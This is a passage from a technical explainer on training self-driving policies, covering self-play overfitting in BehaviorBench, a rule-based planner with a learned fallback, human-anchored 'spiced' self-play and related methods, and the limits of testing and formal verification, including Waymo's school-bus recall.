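Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy overfits to its training partners, meaning that what it learned about driving with them doesn't carry over to others. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because policies that never trained in self-play also do worse when IDM cars replace self-play traffic. The self-play policy loses 22% of its score, while SMART and PDM lose 17% each and the IDM planner loses 27%. IDM cars can't leave their lane to make room, so they may block everyone more often.

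Log replay has a similar problem, because BehaviorBench usually counts hitting a replayed vehicle ahead as the tested car's fault, even if a human driver in that vehicle would have waited. This penalizes an assertive policy more than PDM, which reached its destination in only about a fifth of these scenes.

At-fault collisions give a clearer picture. The table shows the share of interactive scenes in which each planner caused one:

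| Planner | Self-play traffic | SMART | IDM | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 0.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| SMART | 3.5% | 4.3% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| PDM | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| IDM | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.6% |

The best evidence of overfitting comes from SMART traffic, where cars react to others, unlike in log replay. SMART traffic is also no harder than self-play traffic for the other planners. Their collision rates barely change, and PDM scores slightly higher. Yet the self-play policy causes nine times as many collisions in SMART traffic as it does among copies of itself. SMART was also the most realistic traffic model in the study, so this comparison is the most relevant to driving among people.

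The IDM column is more ambiguous. The self-play policy's collision rate rises eightfold, but the rate for SMART, which was trained without self-play, also rises fourfold, and its increase is larger in percentage points. Distelzweig and colleagues suspect that SMART isn't well adapted to traffic that gives way so readily.

The policy does almost as well in aggressive traffic as among its copies, although it never trained with the aggressive cars either. A different network drives those cars, but it also learned by self-play with PPO, and its aggressive setting gives little weight to comfort and lane position. The policy apparently depends on a general driving style that its partners share. For example, it may pull into a small gap because self-play cars usually brake or swerve in time.

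Such a habit isn't quite the same as an arbitrary convention like keeping left. A test like the one in Hanabi could help to tell the two apart, by training several policies with the same reward and putting them in the same traffic. If they collided often, incompatible conventions would be the likely cause, since they would all be equally skilled. BehaviorBench's traffic doesn't include a second such policy. Distelzweig and colleagues also give no error bars, because repeated training would have taken too much computation. Another training run might produce a larger or smaller gap.

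### More training did not close the gap

Distelzweig and colleagues trained the self-play policy for $10^{11}$ steps, about 300 years of driving, and tested saved versions along the way. Its at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero throughout in self-play traffic, but was about ten times as high in IDM traffic and did not steadily improve there with more training. This suggests that lack of experience alone does not explain the collisions in IDM traffic.

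BehaviorBench repeated the experiment with a more complex reward that included most of Gigaflow's terms, such as comfort, lane direction and lane position, and raised the basic collision penalty from 0.5 to 3. The gap between the two kinds of traffic was even larger. This may be partly because a policy learns from the penalty only when collisions happen in training. Once the copies have learned to avoid each other, a higher penalty almost never applies, and the policy gets no practice with drivers who behave differently.

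Gigaflow trained for ten times as many steps, so the experiment doesn't rule out improvement later in training. But the two-driver game suggests no reason to expect it. The policy already has a nearly perfect safety record among its copies, and nothing in its training rewards it for handling other kinds of drivers.

### More varied partners

One response is to make the training partners more varied. Distelzweig and colleagues regard Gigaflow's reward conditioning as a highly effective way to do this, but they note that it needs an enormous amount of training and still requires reward design. Engineers have to find a good range for each weight instead of one good set of weights.

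BehaviorBench doesn't measure how well reward conditioning closes the gap. The comparison leaves out Gigaflow, and Distelzweig and colleagues use their own reward-conditioned policy mainly as traffic. When they had it control the tested car among IDM cars, the aggressive version collided most often, as expected. The cautious version collided slightly more often than the normal one, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic is also dangerous.

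Reward conditioning also varies some habits more than others. In the two-driver game, a cautious driver might lose 3 points in a crash and a reckless one 0.2. Both still do best by swerving to the side that everyone else uses, so a population with very different penalties can settle on a single convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich similarly say that training against a mixture of partners makes a policy more robust but doesn't solve the problem of incompatible conventions. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi, and those agents still cooperated badly with partners from other training runs.

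The variety is still useful, because it discourages a policy from relying on others to brake.

### A rule-based planner with a learned fallback

The other response is to let the self-play policy drive only when simple rules fail. Distelzweig and colleagues call their version PDM+PPO. It chooses what to do in four steps:

1. PDM predicts where the surrounding vehicles will be over the next four seconds, assuming that they keep their current velocity.
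2. It generates 15 possible paths that follow the lane at different speeds, and scores each for safety, progress and comfort.
3. If at least one path scores above zero, the car follows the best one.
4. If all 15 would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over. The planner simulates its eight most probable actions for one second each and picks the one with the best result.

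PDM drives safely but can't change lanes, so it often gets stuck behind an obstacle. The self-play policy can find a way round. Checking the self-play policy's actions against the predicted traffic also counteracts its reliance on other drivers cooperating, because the predicted drivers never make room for it.

On the interactive scenes, the hybrid compares with the self-play policy as follows:

| Traffic | Score, self-play policy | Score, hybrid | At-fault collisions, self-play policy | At-fault collisions, hybrid | Arrivals, self-play policy | Arrivals, hybrid |
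|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 59.4 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 84.9% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 54.1 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 81.5% | 75.4% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 48.5 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 80.2% | 66.7% |
| Log replay | 38.8 | 41.7 | 21.2% | 14.6% | 63.7% | 57.3% |

The hybrid causes fewer collisions in all three kinds of unfamiliar traffic, but it also reaches its destination less often. Its score is higher mainly because it drives more smoothly and keeps to its lane better. This is partly because the hybrid chooses among the policy's actions with the same formula that BehaviorBench uses for scoring. The fall in at-fault collisions is better evidence that the method helps, though the rate in log replay is still high, at 14.6%.

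On the interactive scenes, simulating even a tenth of a second of each action raised the planner's score sharply, but simulating more than one second gradually lowered it. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the decline to the predicted vehicles, which never react. Over several seconds, nearly every gap in dense traffic seems to close, so the planner becomes too cautious. Assuming that other vehicles won't react protects the car from relying on them, but it also means the car doesn't use the room they would give it.

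On nuPlan's standard scenes with reacting traffic, the hybrid scored 92.5, against 92.1 for PDM and 67.2 for a self-play policy trained on nuPlan's maps. The nuPlan simulator was too slow for the one-second simulations, so the fallback there took the policy's most probable action. The learned part added very little, probably because lane-following is enough in most of these scenes. On InterPlan's more interactive scenes, the three scores were close, at 43.2 for the hybrid, 41.7 for PDM and 42.1 for the self-play policy.

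## Spiced self-play: adding half an hour of human driving

BehaviorBench's self-play policy drove well among copies of itself but caused many more collisions in unfamiliar traffic. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues published a way to give a self-play policy human habits without writing them into the reward. They clone a policy from 30 minutes of human driving, freeze it, and penalise the self-play policy for behaving differently from it. They call this spiced self-play because a small amount of human data changes the result so much.

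### Haste in self-play without human data

For comparison, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy by self-play alone, with the same simple reward for arriving safely. This policy nearly always arrived, but it drove very fast, swerved around other cars and drove through narrow gaps. It finished a drive in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds. The human drivers often took more than twice as long, since the recorded scenes last nine seconds and each destination is where the recorded driver ended up.

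The discount of 0.99 per step rewards this haste. Arriving after 38 steps is worth $0.99^{38}$, or 0.68. The spiced policy took 64 steps on average, which is worth 0.53, and a drive that takes 90 steps is worth 0.40. Speed, close passes and sharp swerves carry no penalty as long as the car stays on the road and hits nobody.

A discount closer to 1 would weaken this incentive. Cornelisse and colleagues used 0.99 for both policies, so their experiments don't show how much a different discount would have reduced the haste.

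### Cloning and freezing the anchor

The frozen clone is called the anchor policy. Its training data come from 200 nine-second scenes in Waymo's public recordings. The researchers used only the drives of Waymo's own car, which expert drivers steered by hand, because the recordings track that car most accurately.

The recordings contain positions but no steering or pedal movements, so the researchers calculated which simulator action would have moved the car between each pair of consecutive positions. An action consists of a forward shift, a small sideways shift and a change in heading. They then placed the car at each recorded position in the simulator and stored what it would have observed there. Behavioural cloning on these observations and actions produced the anchor.

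The self-play policy starts with random behaviour rather than as a copy of the anchor. It trains for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### The KL penalty

Self-play training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

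The first term is the ordinary PPO loss, which falls as the policy collects more reward. In the second term, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\rho_{\pi_\theta}$ is the range of observations that come up while the policy drives. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

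$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a)\,\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

It is zero if the policy gives every action the same probability as the anchor, and positive otherwise. Suppose a car approaches a junction and has only three possible actions:

| | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate | Divergence from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Similar policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
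| Hurried policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

For the hurried policy, the sum is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.1}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.2}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.7}=1.36+0-0.19=1.17.$$

Most of this comes from braking, which the anchor does often and the hurried policy rarely does. After multiplication by $\lambda$, the penalty in this situation is 0.088 for the hurried policy and 0.002 for the similar one.

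### When the reward overrules the anchor

A simplified calculation shows how the penalty and the reward combine. Consider a single decision in which action $a$ leads to an expected reward of $Q(a)$. The best compromise between reward and penalty gives each action the probability

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{c-Q(a)},$$

where $c$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action therefore keeps roughly the anchor's probability unless its reward differs from that of the alternatives by an amount that is large compared with $\lambda$.

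Suppose the anchor takes an ordinary action 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. The table shows how often the policy should take the unusual action, using the discounted value of arriving after 64 steps:

| Effect of the unusual action | Change in reward | With the anchor | Without the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a crash | −1.5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Makes no difference to the reward | 0 | 10% | Any share |
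| Saves two steps | +0.01 | 11% | 100% |
| Saves 17 steps | +0.1 | 43% | 100% |

Without an anchor, the hurried action is always the best choice, even if it saves only a tiny amount of time. The anchor makes such small gains hardly matter, but the crash penalty still outweighs the anchor. Real training involves many decisions in a row, and PPO estimates and rescales rewards, so the actual percentages will differ. But the pattern fits the results, in which the spiced policy still arrives sooner than most human drivers would.

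### Why the penalty follows the policy's own driving

Waymo's BC-SAC compares the policy with human drivers only at recorded moments, whereas spiced self-play applies its penalty in the situations that the policy reaches. It can do this because the anchor is a network, so the training program can calculate the anchor's probabilities for any observation, including ones absent from the human recordings. If the penalty applied only at recorded moments, the policy could match the anchor there and drive quite differently elsewhere.

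The drawback is covariate shift, which makes the anchor least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Rowe and colleagues placed the car close to the edge of the road and compared a cloned policy with one trained by self-play. The self-play policy slowed down and steered back into its lane, while the cloned policy steered too little and drifted off the road.

An anchor cloned from half an hour of driving probably has the same weakness, and the penalty then pulls the policy towards a bad action. The reward mostly corrects this. Among replayed cars, the 30-minute anchor arrived safely in 37% of scenes, but the policy trained with it did so in 97%.

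### Human-regularised PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, anchored self-play driving to half an hour of human data before spiced self-play did. Like spiced self-play, their method, human-regularised PPO, uses a cloned anchor, trained on 200 Waymo scenes, and the same kind of KL penalty, with a weight of 0.06.

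They used the much slower Nocturne simulator, in which 140 million training steps took five days, and trained on the same 200 scenes that supplied the human data. Spiced self-play trains for about 140 times as many steps, and its largest runs use 50,000 scenes.

They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, with one randomly chosen vehicle under the policy's control and the others replaying their recordings:

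| | Self-play alone | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| Collided | 27.3% | 14.7% |
| Left the road | 7.0% | 9.3% |

The anchor helped most where drivers had to coordinate. In the training scenes, the unanchored policy collided in 40–65% of drives that crossed at least one other vehicle's path. The anchored policy's collision rate on such drives was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than in self-play. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the improvement to the policy driving more like the recorded drivers and keeping farther from other vehicles.

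### SPACeR

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), from the group that later built TerraZero and SHRED, replaced the small clone with a large model of human traffic. This reference model has 3.2 million parameters and learned from about 500,000 recorded scenes. It receives information about all road users at once, while the policy receives only what one driver can observe. The policy has 65,000 parameters and trained for a billion steps.

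SPACeR calculates the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. Suppose humans pass an obstacle on the left in 49% of cases, pass it on the right in 49%, and drive straight at it in 2%. One policy passes on the left 98% of the time and divides the rest equally, and another chooses all three options equally often:

| Policy | Spiced self-play's direction | SPACeR's direction |
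|---|---|---|
| Nearly always left | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| All three equally often | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Spiced self-play's direction mainly penalises a policy for neglecting what humans often do. Alone, it would favour the policy that drives at the obstacle a third of the time, so the collision penalty has to rule that policy out. SPACeR's direction mainly penalises a policy for doing what humans rarely do, and it allows the policy to follow only one of several human habits.

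On WOSAC, Waymo's realism benchmark, self-play alone scored 0.710, human-regularised PPO 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The best model trained purely by imitation scored 0.766, but SPACeR simulated traffic about ten times as fast.

The quality of the reference model had little effect on realism. SPACeR still reached 0.732 with a reference model of only 0.3 million parameters, which itself scored 0.636. The type of reference model mattered more for stability. Chang and colleagues had to keep the penalty weight at 0.01 when they used a cloned anchor, because higher weights made training unstable. They could raise the weight to 1 with their traffic model and get similar performance.

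They also address the cause of the haste, writing that a reward for reaching a goal encourages agents to accelerate unnaturally. The anchored policy did not need this reward. Removing it slightly improved realism, presumably because the reference model already leads the policy to keep moving.

In most of these experiments, pedestrians and cyclists replayed their recorded movements during training. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell how much of the human-like behaviour comes from the anchor and how much from training among recorded humans. They therefore let the policy control every road user during self-play.

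Applied Intuition, the company behind SPACeR, also sees a use for a weaker anchor. It writes on its *SPACeR* web page that changing the anchor's strength can produce aggressive cut-ins and inattentive pedestrians for testing other planners. A developer who wants a human-like car has to avoid the settings that produce this behaviour.

### Results among replayed human drivers

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human data spiced self-play needs. They cloned anchors from four amounts of driving and tested the resulting policies on 10,000 new scenes. The policy controlled Waymo's car, and the other road users replayed their recordings. The score is the share of scenes in which the car arrived without colliding or leaving the road. The table shows the best policy for each amount:

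| Human data for the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.976 |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. With the 30 minutes of data, the overall score hardly changed because the number of off-road drives rose by about as much as the number of collisions fell.

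Collisions that were not the car's fault rose from about 0.6% to 1.3%. This may be because a car that waits for others is more exposed to replayed cars. The at-fault rule is also lenient. The tested car is at fault only if it is moving towards a vehicle ahead of it, so a car that cuts in and gets hit from behind is not at fault.

The policy performed worse overall with the 10-minute anchor than with no anchor. The anchor's average loss on new recordings was three times that of the 30-minute anchor, so it often gave the human's action a very low probability. The penalty pulled the policy towards these poor predictions.

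The remaining collisions were less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues calculated how much each impact would change the car's velocity, which predicts injuries well. Without an anchor, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed it by more than 15 miles per hour (about 24 km/h). With an anchor, only 2.0% did, and the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The percentages fit 40 of 172 collisions and 1 of 51, so the 2.0% is probably a single collision and its exact value means little. Still, a drop from about 40 severe collisions to one is hard to explain by chance.

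The anchored policy also drove more like the people in the recordings. Its WOSAC realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, and more data didn't improve it further. Its average distance from the human driver's position fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the road and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. In the videos, it kept a larger gap to the car ahead, avoided cutting in and gave way at intersections.

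The gain in realism was much larger than the 0.006 that Chang and colleagues found for human-regularised PPO. The two experiments used different actions, simulators and lengths of training. Chang and colleagues also had to use a much lower penalty weight, which may have been too low to change the policy much.

### Comparison with SMART

The main imitation baseline was SMART, which also drove some of BehaviorBench's traffic. SMART divides vehicle movements into a fixed vocabulary of short pieces and predicts each road user's next piece from the road layout and everyone's previous movements, much as a language model predicts the next word. The strongest version in this comparison learned from the full set of Waymo scenes, then trained further on its own simulated drives to keep its driving close to the recordings.

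The full set contains 500,000 scenes, or 52 days of driving if one counts a single car per scene. Cornelisse and colleagues compared policies trained on different amounts:

| | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 0.379 |
| SMART, 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.654 |
| Spiced self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.968 |

Spiced self-play used 2,500 times less human driving than the best SMART model and caused fewer than half as many at-fault collisions. The scores exaggerate its lead, though, because SMART is designed to simulate traffic, which doesn't require driving to a given point. SMART collided or left the road in about 5% of scenes, so in nearly 30% it must have failed only by missing the destination. SMART was also more realistic than spiced self-play on WOSAC, scoring 0.755.

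The half hour also excludes the road layouts, starting positions and destinations, which came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes (125 hours). When the researchers used only ten scenes for self-play, the policy with the 30-minute anchor caused a collision in 14% of tests, compared with 0.7% with 50,000 scenes. The method depends heavily on these data, though they are cheaper to collect than clean recordings of human actions.

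SMART's results in self-play look much worse. When the full-data model controlled all the road users, 53.5% of them left the road, compared with 0.2–0.6% for the self-play policies. The appendix describes the test but doesn't explain the high rate.

SMART's off-road rate is unlikely to reflect its driving alone. The rate was 55.8% with ten minutes of training data and barely changed with thousands of times more, although the collision rate fell by half. In Chang and colleagues' test, which measured only vehicles, the same kind of model left the road in 9% of cases. SMART's count may include road users that overlap the road's edge whatever the model does, such as pedestrians stepping off the pavement. Until someone explains the figure, it is weak evidence that imitation fails when every driver uses it.

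### Harder scenes and other traffic

Most of the 10,000 test scenes require little coordination, so Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 in which the recorded path of Waymo's car crossed other paths most often. With at least 30 minutes of human data, spiced self-play caused a collision in 2.1–2.8% of these scenes, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone and 2.7% for the best SMART model. They write that spiced self-play keeps its lead over SMART here, which is true of the score but not of at-fault collisions.

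They suspect that the short training scenes contain too few difficult encounters. Their suggested remedies include training more often on difficult scenes, making some drivers blind to others (as Gigaflow does), and occasionally letting the anchor drive the other cars.

The anchor helped less in traffic that reacts. When IDM cars replaced the replayed ones in the 200 scenes, the 30-minute anchor lowered at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, but the overall score stayed at 0.89.

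Other projects have achieved high benchmark scores without anchoring their policies to human driving. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, presents open-source policies that trained only on synthetic data in CARLA maps and come close to the best results on planning benchmarks. Vinitsky, a co-author, also co-wrote both papers on anchoring self-play to half an hour of human data. In *DriveZero*, a policy that never imitated humans scored higher than the replayed human drives on all three nuPlan test sets. But nuPlan's traffic either replays recordings or follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so these scores are little evidence that a policy has learned human conventions.

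Human replay is a limited test of this too, because a policy can do very well by adapting to drivers who never react. Cornelisse and colleagues trained other policies directly against replayed traffic. These caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, fewer than spiced self-play, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of the same policy drove all the cars. Nobody has yet tested a spiced policy with live human drivers, even in a driving simulator.

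### Which human faults an anchor can pass on

Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how sensitive the policy is to the anchor's quality, or how reinforcement learning corrects the anchor's mistakes. The single-decision calculation suggests a partial answer. Mistakes that cause crashes almost disappear, because the penalty for crashing is large. Mistakes that don't affect the reward remain as common as in the anchor, and those that save time become slightly more common.

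The reward has no penalty for speeding, following too closely or rolling through a stop sign. If the recorded drivers did these things, training does little to stop the policy from copying them, and the discount slightly encourages it to do them more often. The expert drivers in Waymo's cars probably have fewer such habits than most people, so an anchor cloned from ordinary drivers might pass on more of them.

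Some good human habits, such as stopping at red lights, may not transfer, because the listed inputs for the anchor and the policy contain no information about traffic lights. When a recorded driver stops at a red light on an empty road, nothing in the anchor's input explains the stop. Spiced self-play is not yet evidence that human data can prevent a trick like the Tartu policy's detour around a red light.

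Leaving the road is the only inherited fault with some evidence behind it. In the 2024 experiments, the off-road rate rose as the penalty weight increased, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky took this as a sign that the policy copied some of the anchor's bad actions. Many of these came from the data preparation rather than the drivers. The simulator allowed only a coarse set of steering angles and accelerations, so replaying the recorded actions took 12% of randomly chosen vehicles off the road. The anchored policies left the road in only 2–4% of drives in the training scenes, so they had learned to avoid most of these errors.

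Replaying the human drives with spiced self-play's finer actions takes the car off the road in 1.2% of scenes. The anchored policies left the road in 1.1–1.4% of scenes, twice as often as the policy without an anchor. The similar rates could be a coincidence, because the anchor's poor steering near the edge of the road could produce the same increase even if no recorded driver had ever left the road.

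Realism scores can't settle the question, because they reward a policy for reproducing faults in the recorded data. Chang and colleagues found recordings in which sensor noise made two vehicles appear to collide. On these scenes, WOSAC gave low scores to simulated drivers that avoided the collision.

None of the three papers measures how often an anchored policy breaks the traffic rules that its human drivers broke. A direct test would be to add a known fault to the demonstrations, such as following the car ahead too closely, and count how often the policy repeats it at different penalty weights.

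## Why a learned policy cannot guarantee a correct output

The 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and the full version of ChauffeurNet got back into its lane in every test on a curve. Results like these show that a failure has become rarer. But a guarantee means that for every observation the car could receive, the policy's action meets a stated requirement, such as never driving past a school bus while its stop arm is out.

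Training alone cannot guarantee that a policy's output is correct. Training improves average performance, tests cover a finite number of cases, the training data leave out most possible inputs, and proving properties of large networks is very hard. Engineers can partly work around these limits by adding other software to the policy, but that software relies on its own assumptions.

### Training improves an average

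Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a crash penalty discourages crashes but does not rule them out. This is why the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined have break-even crash rates. A higher penalty lowers the break-even rate, but never to zero. With a 5-point crash penalty, a habit that saves time worth 0.05 points still raises the average reward if it causes a crash in fewer than 1% of drives. With a 50-point penalty, the threshold is 0.1%.

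An infinite penalty for wrong actions would not guarantee a correct output. During training, the policy gives every available action some probability, however small. If one of those actions carried an infinite penalty, every policy would have an average score of minus infinity, and the score could not be used to tell good policies from bad ones.

Behavioural cloning also minimises an average loss over the recorded moments. Suppose a stopped school bus appears in one of every 100,000 moments. A policy that gives the human's braking a probability of 50% there, instead of 99%, has a loss of 0.69 in those moments instead of 0.01. This raises its average loss by only about 0.000007, which a tiny improvement in ordinary lane keeping would outweigh. Developers can give rare scenes more weight, but training still minimises an average.

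Only a constraint outside the training objective can rule out an action completely. The Tartu policy can never steer by more than 38 degrees, because its list of actions contains no larger angle. A developer could also remove "accelerate" from the list whenever a school bus has its stop arm out. But they would have to write that rule, and the car would have to detect when it applies.

### What a clean test record proves

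A long test without failures is reassuring, and a short calculation shows how much it proves. If failures occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the probability of driving $n$ kilometres without one is about $e^{-\lambda n}$. When this probability is below 5%, a clean test would be surprising, so testers can rule out such a high rate with 95% confidence. The limit is where

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

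If a policy drives some distance without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate at about three divided by that distance. After 3,000 km without a failure, for example, the rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 km.

Road deaths in the United States occur at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles (160 million km). To show that a self-driving car's rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles, a developer needs 300 million miles of driving without a death, or 474 million miles if one death occurs during the test. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) uses the slightly higher rate of 1.09 and calculates that 275 million miles without a death are needed, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

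Waymo now drives enough to make such distances realistic. It says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the last 50 million miles took only three months, but that Waymo still hasn't driven enough to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Waymo's record also includes at least one death. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell, and was struck by another car. Nothing in this description suggests the Waymo car was to blame, but a rate that counts all deaths has to include this one.

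Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so less driving is needed to say something about them. Waymo reports no crashes with a serious or fatal injury in three of its cities. The table applies the rule of three to each, with rates per million miles:

| City | Miles driven | Highest rate compatible with no crashes | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
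| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The clean record is good evidence of an improvement over human drivers in Los Angeles and barely enough evidence in Austin. It is very weak evidence in Atlanta, where human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance and have none about 15% of the time.

The rule assumes that the software stays the same during the test. One Waymo release was in general use from about mid-September to mid-November 2025, when the fleet drove roughly two million miles a week. That is about 18 million miles, so even with no deaths, this release's record could only rule out rates above 17 deaths per 100 million miles. Evidence from earlier releases is still relevant, but only to the extent that the new one drives like them, and this one made the cars drive past stopped school buses.

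Simulated driving is much cheaper, but its results apply to the simulated traffic and may not carry over to real roads. Gigaflow, for example, drove 3 million kilometres between incidents in traffic made up of copies of itself. Engineers can also stage rare situations and learn more per kilometre than they would from ordinary driving, as long as they think of the right situations.

### Inputs unlike the training data

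The behaviour cloning loss depends only on what the network outputs for the recorded observations. Two networks that produce the same outputs for these observations have the same loss, even if one brakes and the other accelerates for every other observation. Reinforcement learning covers more situations, but only those the simulator can produce.

This doesn't mean that a policy behaves randomly in new places. Training usually produces networks that respond similarly to similar inputs, and Gigaflow's policy scored well on nuPlan and Waymax without training on either. There is also a mathematical bound for new inputs that come from the same source as the test data. If a policy makes a mistake in a share $\hat{e}$ of $m$ independent test cases, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

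$$\hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2m}}.$$

With a million test cases and a measured error rate of 0.1%, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 0.22%. But this limit is also for an average, and it holds only for inputs from the same source as the test cases. If a policy was tested in Tartu in summer, the formula gives no limit on its error rate in an icy January.

Waymo's cars have run into such conditions. In December 2025, they stopped and blocked other cars because a large power failure in San Francisco had put out the traffic lights (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to the Arizona Daily Star. It is not clear from either report whether a learned part of the system was at fault. No data set contains all the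 forms that power cuts and roadworks can take, even though both are foreseeable.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that Waymo built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to apply general knowledge to unfamiliar scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can signal that the car should take another route, even if the lane is physically clear. This should reduce the number of unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't limit what the system does in those that remain.

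### Proving a property of the network

The alternative to testing is proof. A verification tool takes a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and tries to prove that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad\text{for every } x \in X.$$

If it succeeds, the result covers every input in $X$, including those that nobody has tested.

First, someone has to write $X$ and $Y$ as formulas. This is manageable for a requirement such as braking when a stationary vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, if the policy receives positions and speeds as numbers. For a camera-based policy, $X$ would have to be the set of all images that show such a vehicle, and no formula describes that set. The Tartu team found that some requirements, such as yielding to another car, are hard to define even with exact positions.

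The other difficulty is the computation needed to check a network. Many networks consist of simple units, called ReLUs, that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with $k$ units has up to $2^k$ on-off patterns, and it computes a different linear function in each. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer in the worst case as the network grows.

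They tested their tool on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units, about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Some of the proofs still took more than a day.

Newer tools avoid checking most patterns by calculating an upper and a lower limit for each unit. These limits are always valid but can be too wide. Suppose two units always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the units separately gives a range from −1 to 1. The tools get tighter limits by dividing the input range into smaller pieces and repeating the calculation for each.

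By 2025, such tools could prove some properties of very large networks. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters in its benchmarks. The tools have to prove that small changes to a given image's pixels can't change the classifier's output. Gigaflow's policy has only three million parameters, so its size alone would not rule out a proof of this kind.

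A proof that covers all traffic situations would be harder, because $X$ would be enormous. Halving the range of each of the five aircraft inputs gives 32 pieces to check, while doing the same for the 1,124 inputs of the policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained gives a number of pieces with 339 digits. A good tool doesn't need to split every input, but the work still tends to grow quickly as $X$ gets wider.

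A useful proof would also have to cover many consecutive steps, including how other drivers might react. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that learned controllers remain stable in closed loop, but for systems with few state variables and no other drivers, such as a pendulum and a drone that moves in two dimensions.

This limit is the most likely of the four to ease as tools improve, but better tools won't help with requirements that nobody can write down.

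### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on October 17. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred, given how many miles the fleet drives.

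In its recall report to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars have features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the report, a software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

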